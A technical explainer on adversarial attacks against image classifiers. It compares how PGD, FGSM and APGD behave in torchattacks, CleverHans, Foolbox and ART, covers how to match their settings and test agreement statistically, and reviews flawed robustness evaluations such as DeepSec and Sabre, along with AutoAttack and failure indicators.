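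In the issues listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests*, one torchattacks user found that PGD with an ε of zero didn't reproduce the clean accuracy, and another found that FGSM with `eps=0` altered the image. As of July 2025, the PGD issue was closed and the FGSM issue was still open. Clipping normalised images would explain both symptoms, as would rounding during the conversion to pixel values and back if the changes were tiny. The PGD issue may have been closed without a code change, since many such reports turn out to be mistakes in the user's own setup.

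### Why did torchattacks' APGD fail only in batches?

In AttackBench's batched runs, torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it made 802 forward and 782 backward passes, fooled the model on every image and scored 98.5% optimality under ℓ∞. It then matched the original code and AdvLib's version, so the algorithm itself works.

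In the Torchattacks source code, APGD first runs the model once on the clean batch to find the images it classifies correctly. It then attacks only those images, and every later forward pass comes with a backward pass. The batched runs must therefore have stopped right after the first check.

The APGD run probably ended with an error. If APGD had returned the clean images without an error, AttackBench's search would have tried again with a larger ε, and the table would show ten or more forward passes. The single pass suggests that the next step failed and that the benchmark caught the error and continued.

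The next step also shrinks the batch, because APGD drops the misclassified images. AttackBench's wrapper counts passes separately for each image, and a smaller batch may have disrupted that count. A batch of one can't shrink, which would explain why the single-image runs worked. But the original APGD ran normally in batches, and torchattacks' code seems to follow it closely. If the original also drops misclassified images, the shrinking batch can't be the whole explanation.

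Running torchattacks' APGD outside the benchmark would show whether the fault is in the attack or in how the benchmark called it. Two images are enough for this test, one that the model classifies correctly and one that it doesn't. Torchattacks' PGD made the expected number of passes in the same batched tests, so this problem doesn't affect its scores.

Batches can cause problems in other libraries too. According to Foolbox's documentation, images in a batch "can currently influence each other a bit" in its Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Cinà and colleagues found that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. Their search was therefore much slower with the other libraries, though the results need not be worse.

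### Why did ART's BIM score so badly under ℓ2?

ART's BIM scored 34.2 on C1 under ℓ2, while ART's PGD scored 96.1, probably because ART's BIM works only under ℓ∞. The class appears to have no norm setting and always to run PGD with the ℓ∞ norm. The AttackBench tables fit this explanation. ART's BIM is in the ℓ2 tables but missing from the ℓ∞ tables for C2, C3 and C4, which do include Foolbox's BIM and ART's PGD. Someone may have mistakenly listed an ℓ∞ attack under ℓ2.

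The search for the smallest budget would then start far too high. Its starting value, ε = 1, is a moderate change to a CIFAR-10 image under ℓ2 but lets every pixel take any value under ℓ∞. If the attack succeeds each time, ten runs of halving bring the budget down to 1/512, or about half a brightness level. On an easily fooled model like C1, the search would use most or all of its runs to reach a sensible budget and have few left to refine it. The resulting changes would also be large in ℓ2 norm, because an ℓ∞ attack moves nearly every pixel by the full amount.

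ART's BIM failed on 7% of the images on C1 at every budget, although an ℓ∞ budget of 1 should be enough to fool an undefended model on practically any image. The benchmark or the attack may therefore have had a second problem.

A single run can test the main explanation. If most pixels in the altered image have changed by exactly the same amount, the attack used ℓ∞. Foolbox avoids this confusion with separate BIM classes for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In ART, users can run BIM under ℓ2 by using PGD with `norm=2` and no random start.

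### Known bugs in the libraries

Cinà and colleagues list several faults in the libraries' other attacks, and these are easier to notice because the attack crashes or refuses to run:

| Library | Attack | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| torchattacks | DeepFool | crashes in a batch if a label equals the number of classes |
| torchattacks | FAB under ℓ1 | crashes because the code has no case for this norm |
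| Foolbox | FMN under ℓ0 | crashes with an out-of-bounds error during projection |
| ART | JSMA | has no untargeted version |

The DeepFool crash involves an invalid label. A model with ten classes numbers them from 0 to 9, so a label of 10 has no matching logit. The Torchattacks documentation makes this mistake easy, since it gives the allowed range as 0 up to and including the number of labels. If a dataset numbers its classes from 1 to 10, only the last class triggers the crash. The labels 1 to 9 are also wrong, but they cause no error in any attack. Accuracy on clean images would be close to zero, which would reveal the problem.

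A user reported what seems to be the same FAB fault to the torchattacks developers in about 2023, and the issue was still open in July 2025. Another report from about 2023, titled "Incorrect random start of PGD L2", was also still open. It probably refers to torchattacks' rule of drawing the starting distance uniformly. A third report, of a very low success rate for ℓ2 PGD, had been closed by then.

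Of these, only the random start is both still open and directly relevant to PGD. Users who need starts that are uniform by volume have to generate them outside the library or change the code.

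## How can two libraries be made to give the same answer?

Two libraries should agree on PGD, apart from rounding, if they attack the same model, images and labels with the same settings and no random start, and if the same function scores both outputs. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, five comparisons in a fixed order show where the two attacks diverge.

### What to fix before running an attack

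All four libraries support PyTorch, so the simplest approach is to run them on one PyTorch model that takes pixel values from 0 to 1, normalises them internally and returns logits. The model should be in evaluation mode and use single precision. Giving every library this model with the same images and the true labels removes most of the wrapper errors described earlier.

Omitting the labels can spoil a comparison. Tuyki reported in *Poor performance of ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch on a simple model and dataset* that PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) succeeded only about 50% of the time on an easy two-class problem, while a plain implementation with the same settings reached 100%. The issue shows no reply, but the cause may be that the script gives ART no labels, so ART has to predict them. ART picks the class with the largest output, and this model has only one output, so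 every input gets the same label. That label is wrong for about half the inputs, and on those inputs the attack makes the model more confident in the right answer.

Batches should also be the same size in every library, because batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. ART splits its input into batches itself, so its `batch_size` needs to be set to match the others. It is easiest to start with about 100 images on a CPU and move to a graphics card (GPU) once the results match.

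### One PGD setting in four libraries

The table translates ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, 20 steps and no random start.

| Setting | torchattacks | CleverHans (PyTorch) | Foolbox 3 | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | `PGD` class | `norm=np.inf` | `LinfPGD` class | `norm=np.inf` |
| ε | `eps=8/255` | `eps=8/255` | `epsilons=8/255`, in the call | `eps=8/255` |
| α | `alpha=2/255` | `eps_iter=2/255` | `abs_stepsize=2/255` | `eps_step=2/255` |
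| 20 steps | `steps=20` | `nb_iter=20` | `steps=20` | `max_iter=20` |
| No random start | `random_start=False` | `rand_init=False` | `random_start=False` | `num_random_init=0` |
| Pixel range | always 0 to 1 | `clip_min=0, clip_max=1` | `bounds=(0, 1)`, in the wrapper | `clip_values=(0, 1)`, in the wrapper |

In code, for a ten-class model on an ordinary processor:

```python
import numpy as np, torch, torchattacks
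import foolbox as fb
from cleverhans.torch.attacks.projected_gradient_descent import (
    projected_gradient_descent)
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

eps, alpha, steps = 8/255, 2/255, 20
model.eval()

# torchattacks
attack = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=eps, alpha=alpha, steps=steps,
                          random_start=False)
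x_ta = attack(x, y)

# CleverHans
x_ch = projected_gradient_descent(
    model, x, eps=eps, eps_iter=alpha, nb_iter=steps, norm=np.inf,
    clip_min=0, clip_max=1, y=y, rand_init=False).detach()

# Foolbox
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1), device="cpu")
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(abs_stepsize=alpha, steps=steps,
                            random_start=False)
_, x_fb, _ = attack(fmodel, x, y, epsilons=eps)

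# ART
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model, loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=tuple(x.shape[1:]), nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0, 1), device_type="cpu")
attack = ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch(
    estimator=classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=eps, eps_step=alpha,
    max_iter=steps, num_random_init=0, batch_size=len(x))
x_art = torch.from_numpy(attack.generate(x=x.numpy(), y=y.numpy()))
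```

The argument names for torchattacks and Foolbox match their documentation. Most of the ART names match Tuyki's script, which used ART 1.19.0, and the CleverHans names match IRT SystemX's copy of the library. Python's `help` function shows whether the installed versions still use these names, which can change. Examples in the Torchattacks project description set the number of steps with `iters=40`, but the current class calls this argument `steps` and doesn't accept `iters`.

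Foolbox's step size is the easiest setting to get wrong. If a user enters 2/255 as `rel_stepsize`, each step is 2/255 of ε, or about 0.06 brightness levels. The 20 steps together then move a pixel by at most 1.25 of the permitted 8 levels. The correct relative value is 0.25. According to the Foolbox documentation, `abs_stepsize` takes precedence if the user sets both.

### One scoring function for all four

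The function below counts an image as fooled if the model classified it correctly before the attack and gets it wrong afterwards. It also checks the budget and the pixel range, with a small tolerance for rounding.

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def fooled(x_adv):
    change = (x_adv - x).abs().flatten(1).amax(1)
    in_range = ((x_adv > -1e-6) & (x_adv < 1 + 1e-6)).flatten(1).all(1)
    right_before = model(x).argmax(1) == y
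    wrong_after = model(x_adv).argmax(1) != y
    return right_before & wrong_after & in_range & (change <= eps + 1e-6)
```

It returns one true or false value per image. Those values are worth saving, because the statistical test further on needs them.

### Five comparisons, in order

Each comparison adds one part of the attack to what the previous one tested, so the first mismatch narrows down the cause.

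| Compare | If the results differ, check |
|---|---|
| 1. Logits on clean images | normalisation, colour-channel order, training mode, precision |
| 2. The gradient for one image | loss, labels, a second softmax |
| 3. FGSM images at ε = 8/255 | the pixel scale of ε, clipping limits |
| 4. PGD images after one step | step size, random start |
| 5. PGD images after 20 steps | projection, labels that change between steps, rounding |

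The first comparison should use the logits, since two versions of a model can predict the same classes and still have different gradients. Torchattacks and CleverHans call the model directly. Foolbox and ART wrap it, so Foolbox's `fmodel(x)` and ART's `classifier.predict(x.numpy())` should return the same numbers as `model(x)`. Nicolae and colleagues document that `predict` returned probabilities by default in early versions of ART.

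**One gradient.** ART's wrapper has a `loss_gradient` function that returns the gradient. For Foolbox, the user can compute the cross-entropy from `fmodel(x)` and differentiate it. If two gradients differ, their ratio helps to identify the reason:

- A constant ratio equal to the batch size means that one loss is a sum and the other an average, which doesn't affect an ℓ∞ attack.
- Ratios of about 4.05, 4.12 and 3.82 in the red, green and blue channels mean that one gradient is for normalised CIFAR-10 pixels.
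- A ratio of −1 means that one attack has its targeted option on.
- If the ratio changes from run to run, dropout is probably active.

With FGSM, every pixel should change by exactly 8 brightness levels, unless it reaches black or white first or its gradient is zero. If the largest change is about 2 levels, one library probably applied ε to normalised values.

When run for one step (`steps=1` or the equivalent argument), PGD should return the same image as FGSM with ε = 2/255. If the pixel changes aren't whole numbers of brightness levels, the random start is still on or the step size is wrong.

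If the images match after one step but not after 20, one can find the first differing step by running both libraries for 10 steps, then for 5 if the images differ or 15 if they match, and so on. This works because the attack has no random start and each library returns its last iterate.

A mismatch that first appears at step 5 points to the projection. Four steps of 2 levels take a pixel exactly to the edge of the budget, so the projection can't shorten any step before the fifth. Torchattacks projects the image and then clips it to the pixel range, while IRT SystemX's copy of CleverHans clips, projects and clips again. The order can matter under ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ the results are the same apart from rounding, because both orders move each pixel to the nearest value that satisfies both limits.

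### Adding the random start

Once the fixed-start attacks match, the random start can be turned back on. Passing the same noisy images to every library with the random start off would also give them a shared starting point, but each library would then centre the budget on the noisy image, so the result could end up as far as 2ε from the original.

For torchattacks and CleverHans, setting the same seed with `torch.manual_seed` immediately before each attack should produce the same random starting points, since both fill a tensor of the same shape with PyTorch's uniform random numbers. In Foolbox, a user can write a subclass whose `get_random_start` method returns saved starting points. ART appears to draw its starting points with NumPy, so a PyTorch seed wouldn't control them.

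Setting `rand_minmax=eps` explicitly is safer in CleverHans. If a user leaves it unset in IRT SystemX's copy, the code uses +ε for both ends of the random range, so every pixel starts at +ε (before clipping) whatever the seed. This may be a slip in the copy rather than in CleverHans itself.

The alternative is to run each library with many seeds and compare the averages. Under ℓ∞, the starting points should at least follow the same distribution. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that most ℓ∞ implementations found online draw these points uniformly between −ε and ε.

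The restart results in *WITCHcraft*, which come from a similar model, imply a standard deviation between seeds of at most about 0.43 percentage points for 1,000 images. The difference between two ten-seed averages would then have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, so a gap of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely to be chance. If a library produces exactly the same images for every seed, its random start isn't working.

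### How close is close enough?

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order can vary between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further causes of variation in deep-learning frameworks: automatic selection among algorithms for the same operation, and atomic operations, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

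These tiny errors can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient. At ε = 8/255, the two images then differ by 16 brightness levels at that pixel after FGSM, or by 4 after one PGD step. PGD computes its next gradient at the altered image, so one flipped pixel can lead to others. After 20 steps, the images may differ in many places even though both libraries' code does the same thing.

If rounding is why some pixels differ after FGSM, the gradient at those pixels, recomputed in double precision, should be very small compared with its typical size elsewhere. FGSM in Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, treats gradients below a threshold as zero. A comparison can use a threshold in the same way, leaving out pixels with gradients of smaller magnitude and requiring all the others to match.

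PyTorch has settings that force deterministic operations, but different kinds of GPU can still give different results. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different kinds of GPU can have similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. Both libraries should therefore run on the same machine.

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) found that this noise did not change the average success rate of FGSM or PGD. They tested 100 trained copies of a network that classifies points in a graph, scoring 500 points under five strengths of each attack. In all ten cases, the average number of correct answers was the same with deterministic operations as over 10,000 non-deterministic runs. Under the strongest PGD, for example, both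 averages were 301 out of 500.

This is some evidence that success rates can agree even when individual computations don't. But the networks didn't classify images, and the experiment varied the operations only when scoring the attacked inputs, not when computing the attack.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues also report accuracy losses of up to 4.6%, which come from a deliberate attack and not from ordinary noise. They ran a second program on the same GPU and tuned it to disturb the order of the sums. (The largest loss in their printed table is 13 points of the graph out of 500, or 2.6 percentage points.)

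The best baseline for comparing two attack libraries is how much one library's results vary between runs. One can run it twice on the GPU, the second time with a different batch size, and count the images that only one run fools. If the two libraries differ on about as many images, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If two runs of one library differ on 2 images in 1,000 but the two libraries differ on 30, the attacks still differ in some other way.

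### Is a gap in success rates more than chance?

Suppose library A fools 500 of 1,000 images. As an estimate of the rate on all images of this kind, 50% has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. If library B fools 520, the 2-point gap looks like noise. But this margin mostly reflects which images happened to be in the sample, and both libraries attacked the same ones. If the sample contains many easy images, both rates rise together.

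McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores the images that both libraries fool and those that neither fools. Let $b$ be the number that only A fools and $c$ the number that only B fools. If neither attack is stronger, each of these images is equally likely to be in either group, like a series of $b + c$ coin tosses. Here are two ways to get the same success rates:

| | Both fool | Only A | Only B | Neither | A's ASR | B's ASR | p-value |
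|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 495 | 5 | 25 | 475 | 50% | 52% | 0.0003 |
| Case 2 | 420 | 80 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 52% | 0.16 |

In case 1, 30 coin tosses would split as unevenly as 5 to 25 only about 3 times in 10,000, so B is almost certainly stronger on images like these. In case 2, a split of 80 to 100 could easily happen by chance.

The size of the gap matters as well as the p-value. With $n$ images, its 95% margin is

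$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which is 1.1 points in case 1 and 2.6 points in case 2. B's advantage is therefore between about 0.9 and 3.1 points in case 1, while in case 2 it could be anything from −0.6 to 4.6.

When checking whether two implementations match, the total number of disagreements, $b + c$, is more informative than the p-value from McNemar's test, which tests only whether one attack is stronger. In case 2 the libraries disagree on 180 images, so with matched settings and a fixed start the attacks plainly differ, even though neither is clearly stronger. The test also can't reach the usual 5% level with five or fewer disagreements, even if they all go the same way. If two libraries agree on all 1,000 images, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than 0.3% of images in general.

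Two libraries can disagree on some images just because their attacks start from random points. On the model in *WITCHcraft*, two seeds of the same attack could disagree on up to 37 images in 1,000, so 30 disagreements split evenly between the libraries would be normal. The same number would need an explanation if both attacks used a fixed start.

### Has anyone published a matched test?

No published study seems to compare PGD in all four libraries with matched settings and report agreement image by image. Kim's 50-image comparison of torchattacks, Foolbox and ART, described earlier, comes closest.

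AdverTorch, another attack library, has tests that compare its attacks with those in other libraries. Borealis AI's *A Toolbox for Adversarial Robustness Research* (2018) describes testing some of AdverTorch's attacks against CleverHans and Foolbox 1.3.2, but doesn't give numerical results or specify whether the tested attacks included FGSM and PGD. Two other attacks had passed against an earlier version of CleverHans but failed against a later one, so a match between two libraries may not hold for other versions.

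SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* offers one PGD interface that can run SecML-Torch's own code, Foolbox's or AdvLib's. A user enters the budget, step size and number of steps once, which avoids mistakes in translating these settings between libraries. Of the four libraries compared here, however, it supports only Foolbox.

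## What should be checked before trusting a reported attack success rate?

Two libraries can agree on every image and still both mislead about a model's robustness. On a distilled network, for instance, PGD can get a gradient of zero in all four libraries, and the matching results would make the network look robust. Agreement shows only that the attacks are alike, so their strength needs separate evidence. Some of that evidence is already in the paper that reports the success rate.

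### Checks that need only the paper

A complete report should give the library and its version, the norm, ε and the pixel scale, the step size α and its unit, the number of steps, the starting point, the restarts, the loss and the images counted in the success rate. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low success rate comes from a robust model or from an attack with too few steps. "PGD with default settings" is not enough, because the defaults differ so much between libraries and versions.

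The results can also reveal a weak attack. Any change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so the true success rate can't fall as ε grows. The measured rate may still drop, especially for FGSM, which tries only one point and may overshoot. For PGD, a drop means that the attack missed adversarial examples it had found at a smaller budget. This check requires results at more than one ε, which is another reason to report the curve of robust accuracy against ε that Cinà and colleagues prefer.

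Very large budgets give a stricter test. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The model assigns that grey image a single class, which is correct for at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. If the reported robust accuracy at this budget is above 10%, the attack must have missed adversarial examples. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%.

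PGD should also beat FGSM, because it can correct its direction after each step. If PGD does slightly worse, the settings may be the cause, since Foolbox's default PGD falls slightly short of FGSM on a linear loss. A much worse result suggests misleading gradients or a bug in the code.

A defence called Sabre failed this check in 2024. The paper introducing it reported that it cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at ε = 8/255, yet 100 steps of PGD did worse against it than one step of FGSM. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) argues that the paper's own figures were enough to show that the evaluation was wrong. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of the evaluation code lowered robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's inventors then added a component to fix the defence,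 but it contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline.

### DeepSec, a benchmark with faulty attacks

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a PyTorch platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They wrote their own versions of the attacks and, on MNIST with ε = 0.3, reported success rates of 30.4% for FGSM, 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD.

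PGD did beat FGSM, but all three rates were suspiciously low. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) noted that earlier work had reached 100% with BIM and PGD. Using a new implementation of FGSM, Carlini fooled DeepSec's own model on 66% of images. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini had run CleverHans's FGSM on a TensorFlow copy of the model and reached 61%. The same images fooled the original PyTorch model at the same rate, so the copying hadn't caused the difference.

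The FGSM results also varied far too much between runs. Over 16 runs of DeepSec's code, Carlini measured a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. FGSM without a random start should return the same images every time, so something else must have varied, such as the test images or, if dropout was left on, the model's outputs. Drawing a fresh sample of 1,000 images for each run would by itself have given a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

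Carlini also found errors in the design of the experiments:

- DeepSec created adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tried them on the defended ones. This measures only whether attacks transfer.
- Ling and colleagues ranked defences by their average result over many attacks, although a real attacker would choose the strongest one.
- They used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6, enough to turn any image grey. On MNIST, the attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.
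- Different attacks had different denominators. An attack called LLC, which aims for the class the model considers least likely, had a success rate of 39% against one defence, while its stronger iterative version had 16.3%. But the rate for LLC counted only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, so it stood for about 52 images. The iterative attack fooled 163 out of 1,000.

The paper and the code didn't always match. For FGSM with a random start, the draft critique cites an ε of 0.05 in the paper and 0.1 in the instructions for the code. The paper also omitted the number of steps for the gradient-based attacks.

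In the GitHub thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), one of DeepSec's developers replied that the paper covered only attackers who don't know about the defence. The developer also argued that tailored attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that one is the best, and that users could load most defended models into DeepSec and attack them directly. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should state the limitation too, because a conference speaker had already cited DeepSec as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

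An ordinary attack run directly on each defended model would have been a much better test than transfer, even though the developer was right that no one can prove an attack is the best. The exchange also left the low FGSM figure unexplained. Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DeepSec appeared. The code last changed on 21 May 2019 and had 15 open issues when ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* recorded it.

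Carlini examined four of DeepSec's attacks and one of its defences and found a significant flaw in each. Ling and colleagues could have caught the error in DeepSec's FGSM before publication by running CleverHans on the same model. Comparing libraries is a good way to find bugs, though it can't detect a weakness the libraries share.

### Checks that need more runs

Anyone with access to the model can change one part of the attack at a time and see whether the result moves. These changes are in rough order of cost:

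| Change | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Set ε to 1 | whether the attack works at all | success below 100% |
| Use a step four times shorter, then four times longer | overshooting or slow progress | robust accuracy falls clearly |
| Replace cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR | vanishing gradients | robust accuracy falls clearly |
| Take ten times as many steps | stopping too early | robust accuracy falls clearly |
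| Add ten restarts | poor local maxima | robust accuracy falls clearly |
| Run a gradient-free attack | misleading gradients | it beats PGD |

The test with ε = 1 needs a suitable step size. With the torchattacks defaults, ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by less than 0.08, so the attack may fail only because it can't change the pixels enough. A step size of about 0.1 with a few dozen steps avoids this.

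Small falls in robust accuracy are normal when an attack is strengthened. In the experiments described earlier, extra steps or restarts lowered it by less than two percentage points on one robust model, and a better loss function lowered it by about five on average across 43 models. A fall of 48 points, as with ensemble diversity, means the original figure was not a useful measure of robustness.

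A gradient-free attack has less information than PGD and should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and Hein used a gradient-free attack called Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. On a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it left a robust accuracy of 53%, compared with 44% for their best gradient-based attack. The comparison is less reliable on MNIST, where Square Attack was slightly stronger than the gradient-based attacks on nearly every robust model they tested.

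### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic tests, which they call indicators of attack failure. Each indicator looks for a different fault and comes with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | Triggers when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | approximate the part of the model that blocks it |
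| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by at least 10% on average between the image and 100 nearby points | average the gradient over nearby points |
| Silent success | an earlier iterate fools the model but the returned one doesn't | return the best iterate |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps | take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the example fools the model used for the attack but not the full defended model | attack the full defence |
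| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

The approximation used for unavailable gradients is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Suppose a defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. With BPDA, the forward pass still compresses the image, but the backward pass treats the compression as if it left the image unchanged.

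For unstable predictions, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ the losses at $s = 100$ random points around it. The indicator calculates

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.3 on average at the nearby points, $V$ is 15% and the indicator triggers. Pintor and colleagues say the points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image, but their pseudo-code moves each pixel value by up to 0.0005. For a CIFAR-10 image, this typically puts the points about 0.016 away, so anyone who reimplements the test should state which version they used.

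The order matters because some faults make the later tests pointless. Pintor and colleagues first check the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images, and repair any problem before running the full attack. They then check for silent successes, unfinished runs and transfer failures. If the attack still fails, they remove the limit on ε for ten images. For the three indicators that use ten images, a problem on one image counts as a fault.

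The next table gives robust accuracy for the seven defences that Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated. It covers the original attack, APGD with two losses, and the original attack after repairing the failures that the indicators detected. Except for the repaired attack, the JPEG figures come from examples made without the compression step.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired | Indicators triggered by the original attack |
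|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
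| Detector-based defence | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

Every original evaluation triggered at least two indicators, while sound evaluations of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same models. They report that any threshold between 10% and 30% would have worked for unstable predictions, so the exact value of that one matters little. They preferred strict thresholds because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fault.

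They also ran APGD on six more recent robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which may be too strong. APGD's first step is twice as long as ε, so with no limit on ε the attack crosses the whole pixel range at once and behaves very differently from an attack at 8/255. On one of the six, a network trained with extra unlabelled images, Croce and Hein's four attacks together left a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and the best single attack left 59.54%. A failed unconstrained attack is a good reason to try another attack, but it doesn't show how far off the reported figure is.

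Passing all six tests doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues point out that the indicators find only known faults and that a stronger attack may still exist.

### AutoAttack and APGD's step-size rule

AutoAttack takes a different approach and runs four varied attacks with fixed settings, so that users have nothing to tune. Croce and Hein count an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds:

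- APGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps.
- Targeted APGD runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a version of the DLR loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, also targets nine classes for 100 steps each.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random attempts without using gradients.

For a target class $t$, with $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$th-highest logit, the targeted loss is

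$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

If all four attacks fail on an image, testing it takes at least 8,800 passes through the model, about 220 times as many as a 20-step PGD attack.

APGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in its step size α, which starts at 2ε and can only shrink. Each move also keeps part of the previous one:

$$z = \text{project}(x_t + \alpha\, d_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{project}\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

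Here $d_t$ is the same direction as in PGD, and "project" returns the nearest image within the budget and the pixel range.

At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve α. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size didn't change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far hasn't improved since then.

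After halving the step size α, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. Long early steps explore the ε-ball before shorter ones refine the best point. If APGD halves α at every checkpoint, the last step is ε/128 long.

The one-pixel example in which ART's attack jumped between −ε and ε forever shows why this helps. APGD also jumps from 0 to ε, but it keeps part of its previous move, so it then goes to −0.25ε and 0.375ε, where the model is wrong. Even without that carry-over, halving α twice would reduce it to 0.5ε, and the next step from the clean image would succeed.

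Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, APGD beat all six on 32 of the models. It lost mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

They then ran the full AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of the models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of those. The variety of attacks was important. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 89% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD.

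### Where AutoAttack still fails

The loss of a k-winners-take-all network jumps between almost identical images, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. APGD adapts its step size but still relies on that gradient. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, robust accuracy was 35% under APGD with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR, compared with 9% under a tailored attack.

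The tailored attack smooths out the jumps by averaging each gradient over 2,000 points, so a single step takes as much computation as 20 runs of 100-step PGD. Even so, 9% may be too high. The attack still hadn't finished on 6% of the images, and it failed on two of ten images with no limit on ε.

Pintor and colleagues ran only APGD here, and the rest of AutoAttack would probably have helped. Croce and Hein tested a k-winners-take-all network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Square Attack reduced its robust accuracy to 20%, compared with 32% for targeted APGD and 40% for APGD with cross-entropy, while FAB fooled no images. The full AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, whereas the defence's inventors had reported 52.4%. The 18.5% and the 9% may come from different networks, so the gap between them only roughly shows what AutoAttack missed. But a reader who saw Square Attack beat every gradient-based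 attack by at least 12 points would have known that something was wrong.

Other defences need tailored attacks for other reasons. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences. The defences' inventors had already tried tailored attacks on nearly all of them, yet the new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13. These attacks used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack cannot be automated.

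They also describe a fault that more steps or restarts can't fix. Some evaluations used a loss that can reach its maximum on an image the model classifies correctly, so even a perfect search for the maximum could fail to produce a wrong answer. The remedy is to choose the simplest loss for which higher values always mean a stronger attack.

Croce and Hein recommend their AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its results are most convincing for ordinary networks with adversarial training. A defence that adds randomness, a detector or a processing step also needs an attack designed for that part.

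### Practice in 2025 and 2026

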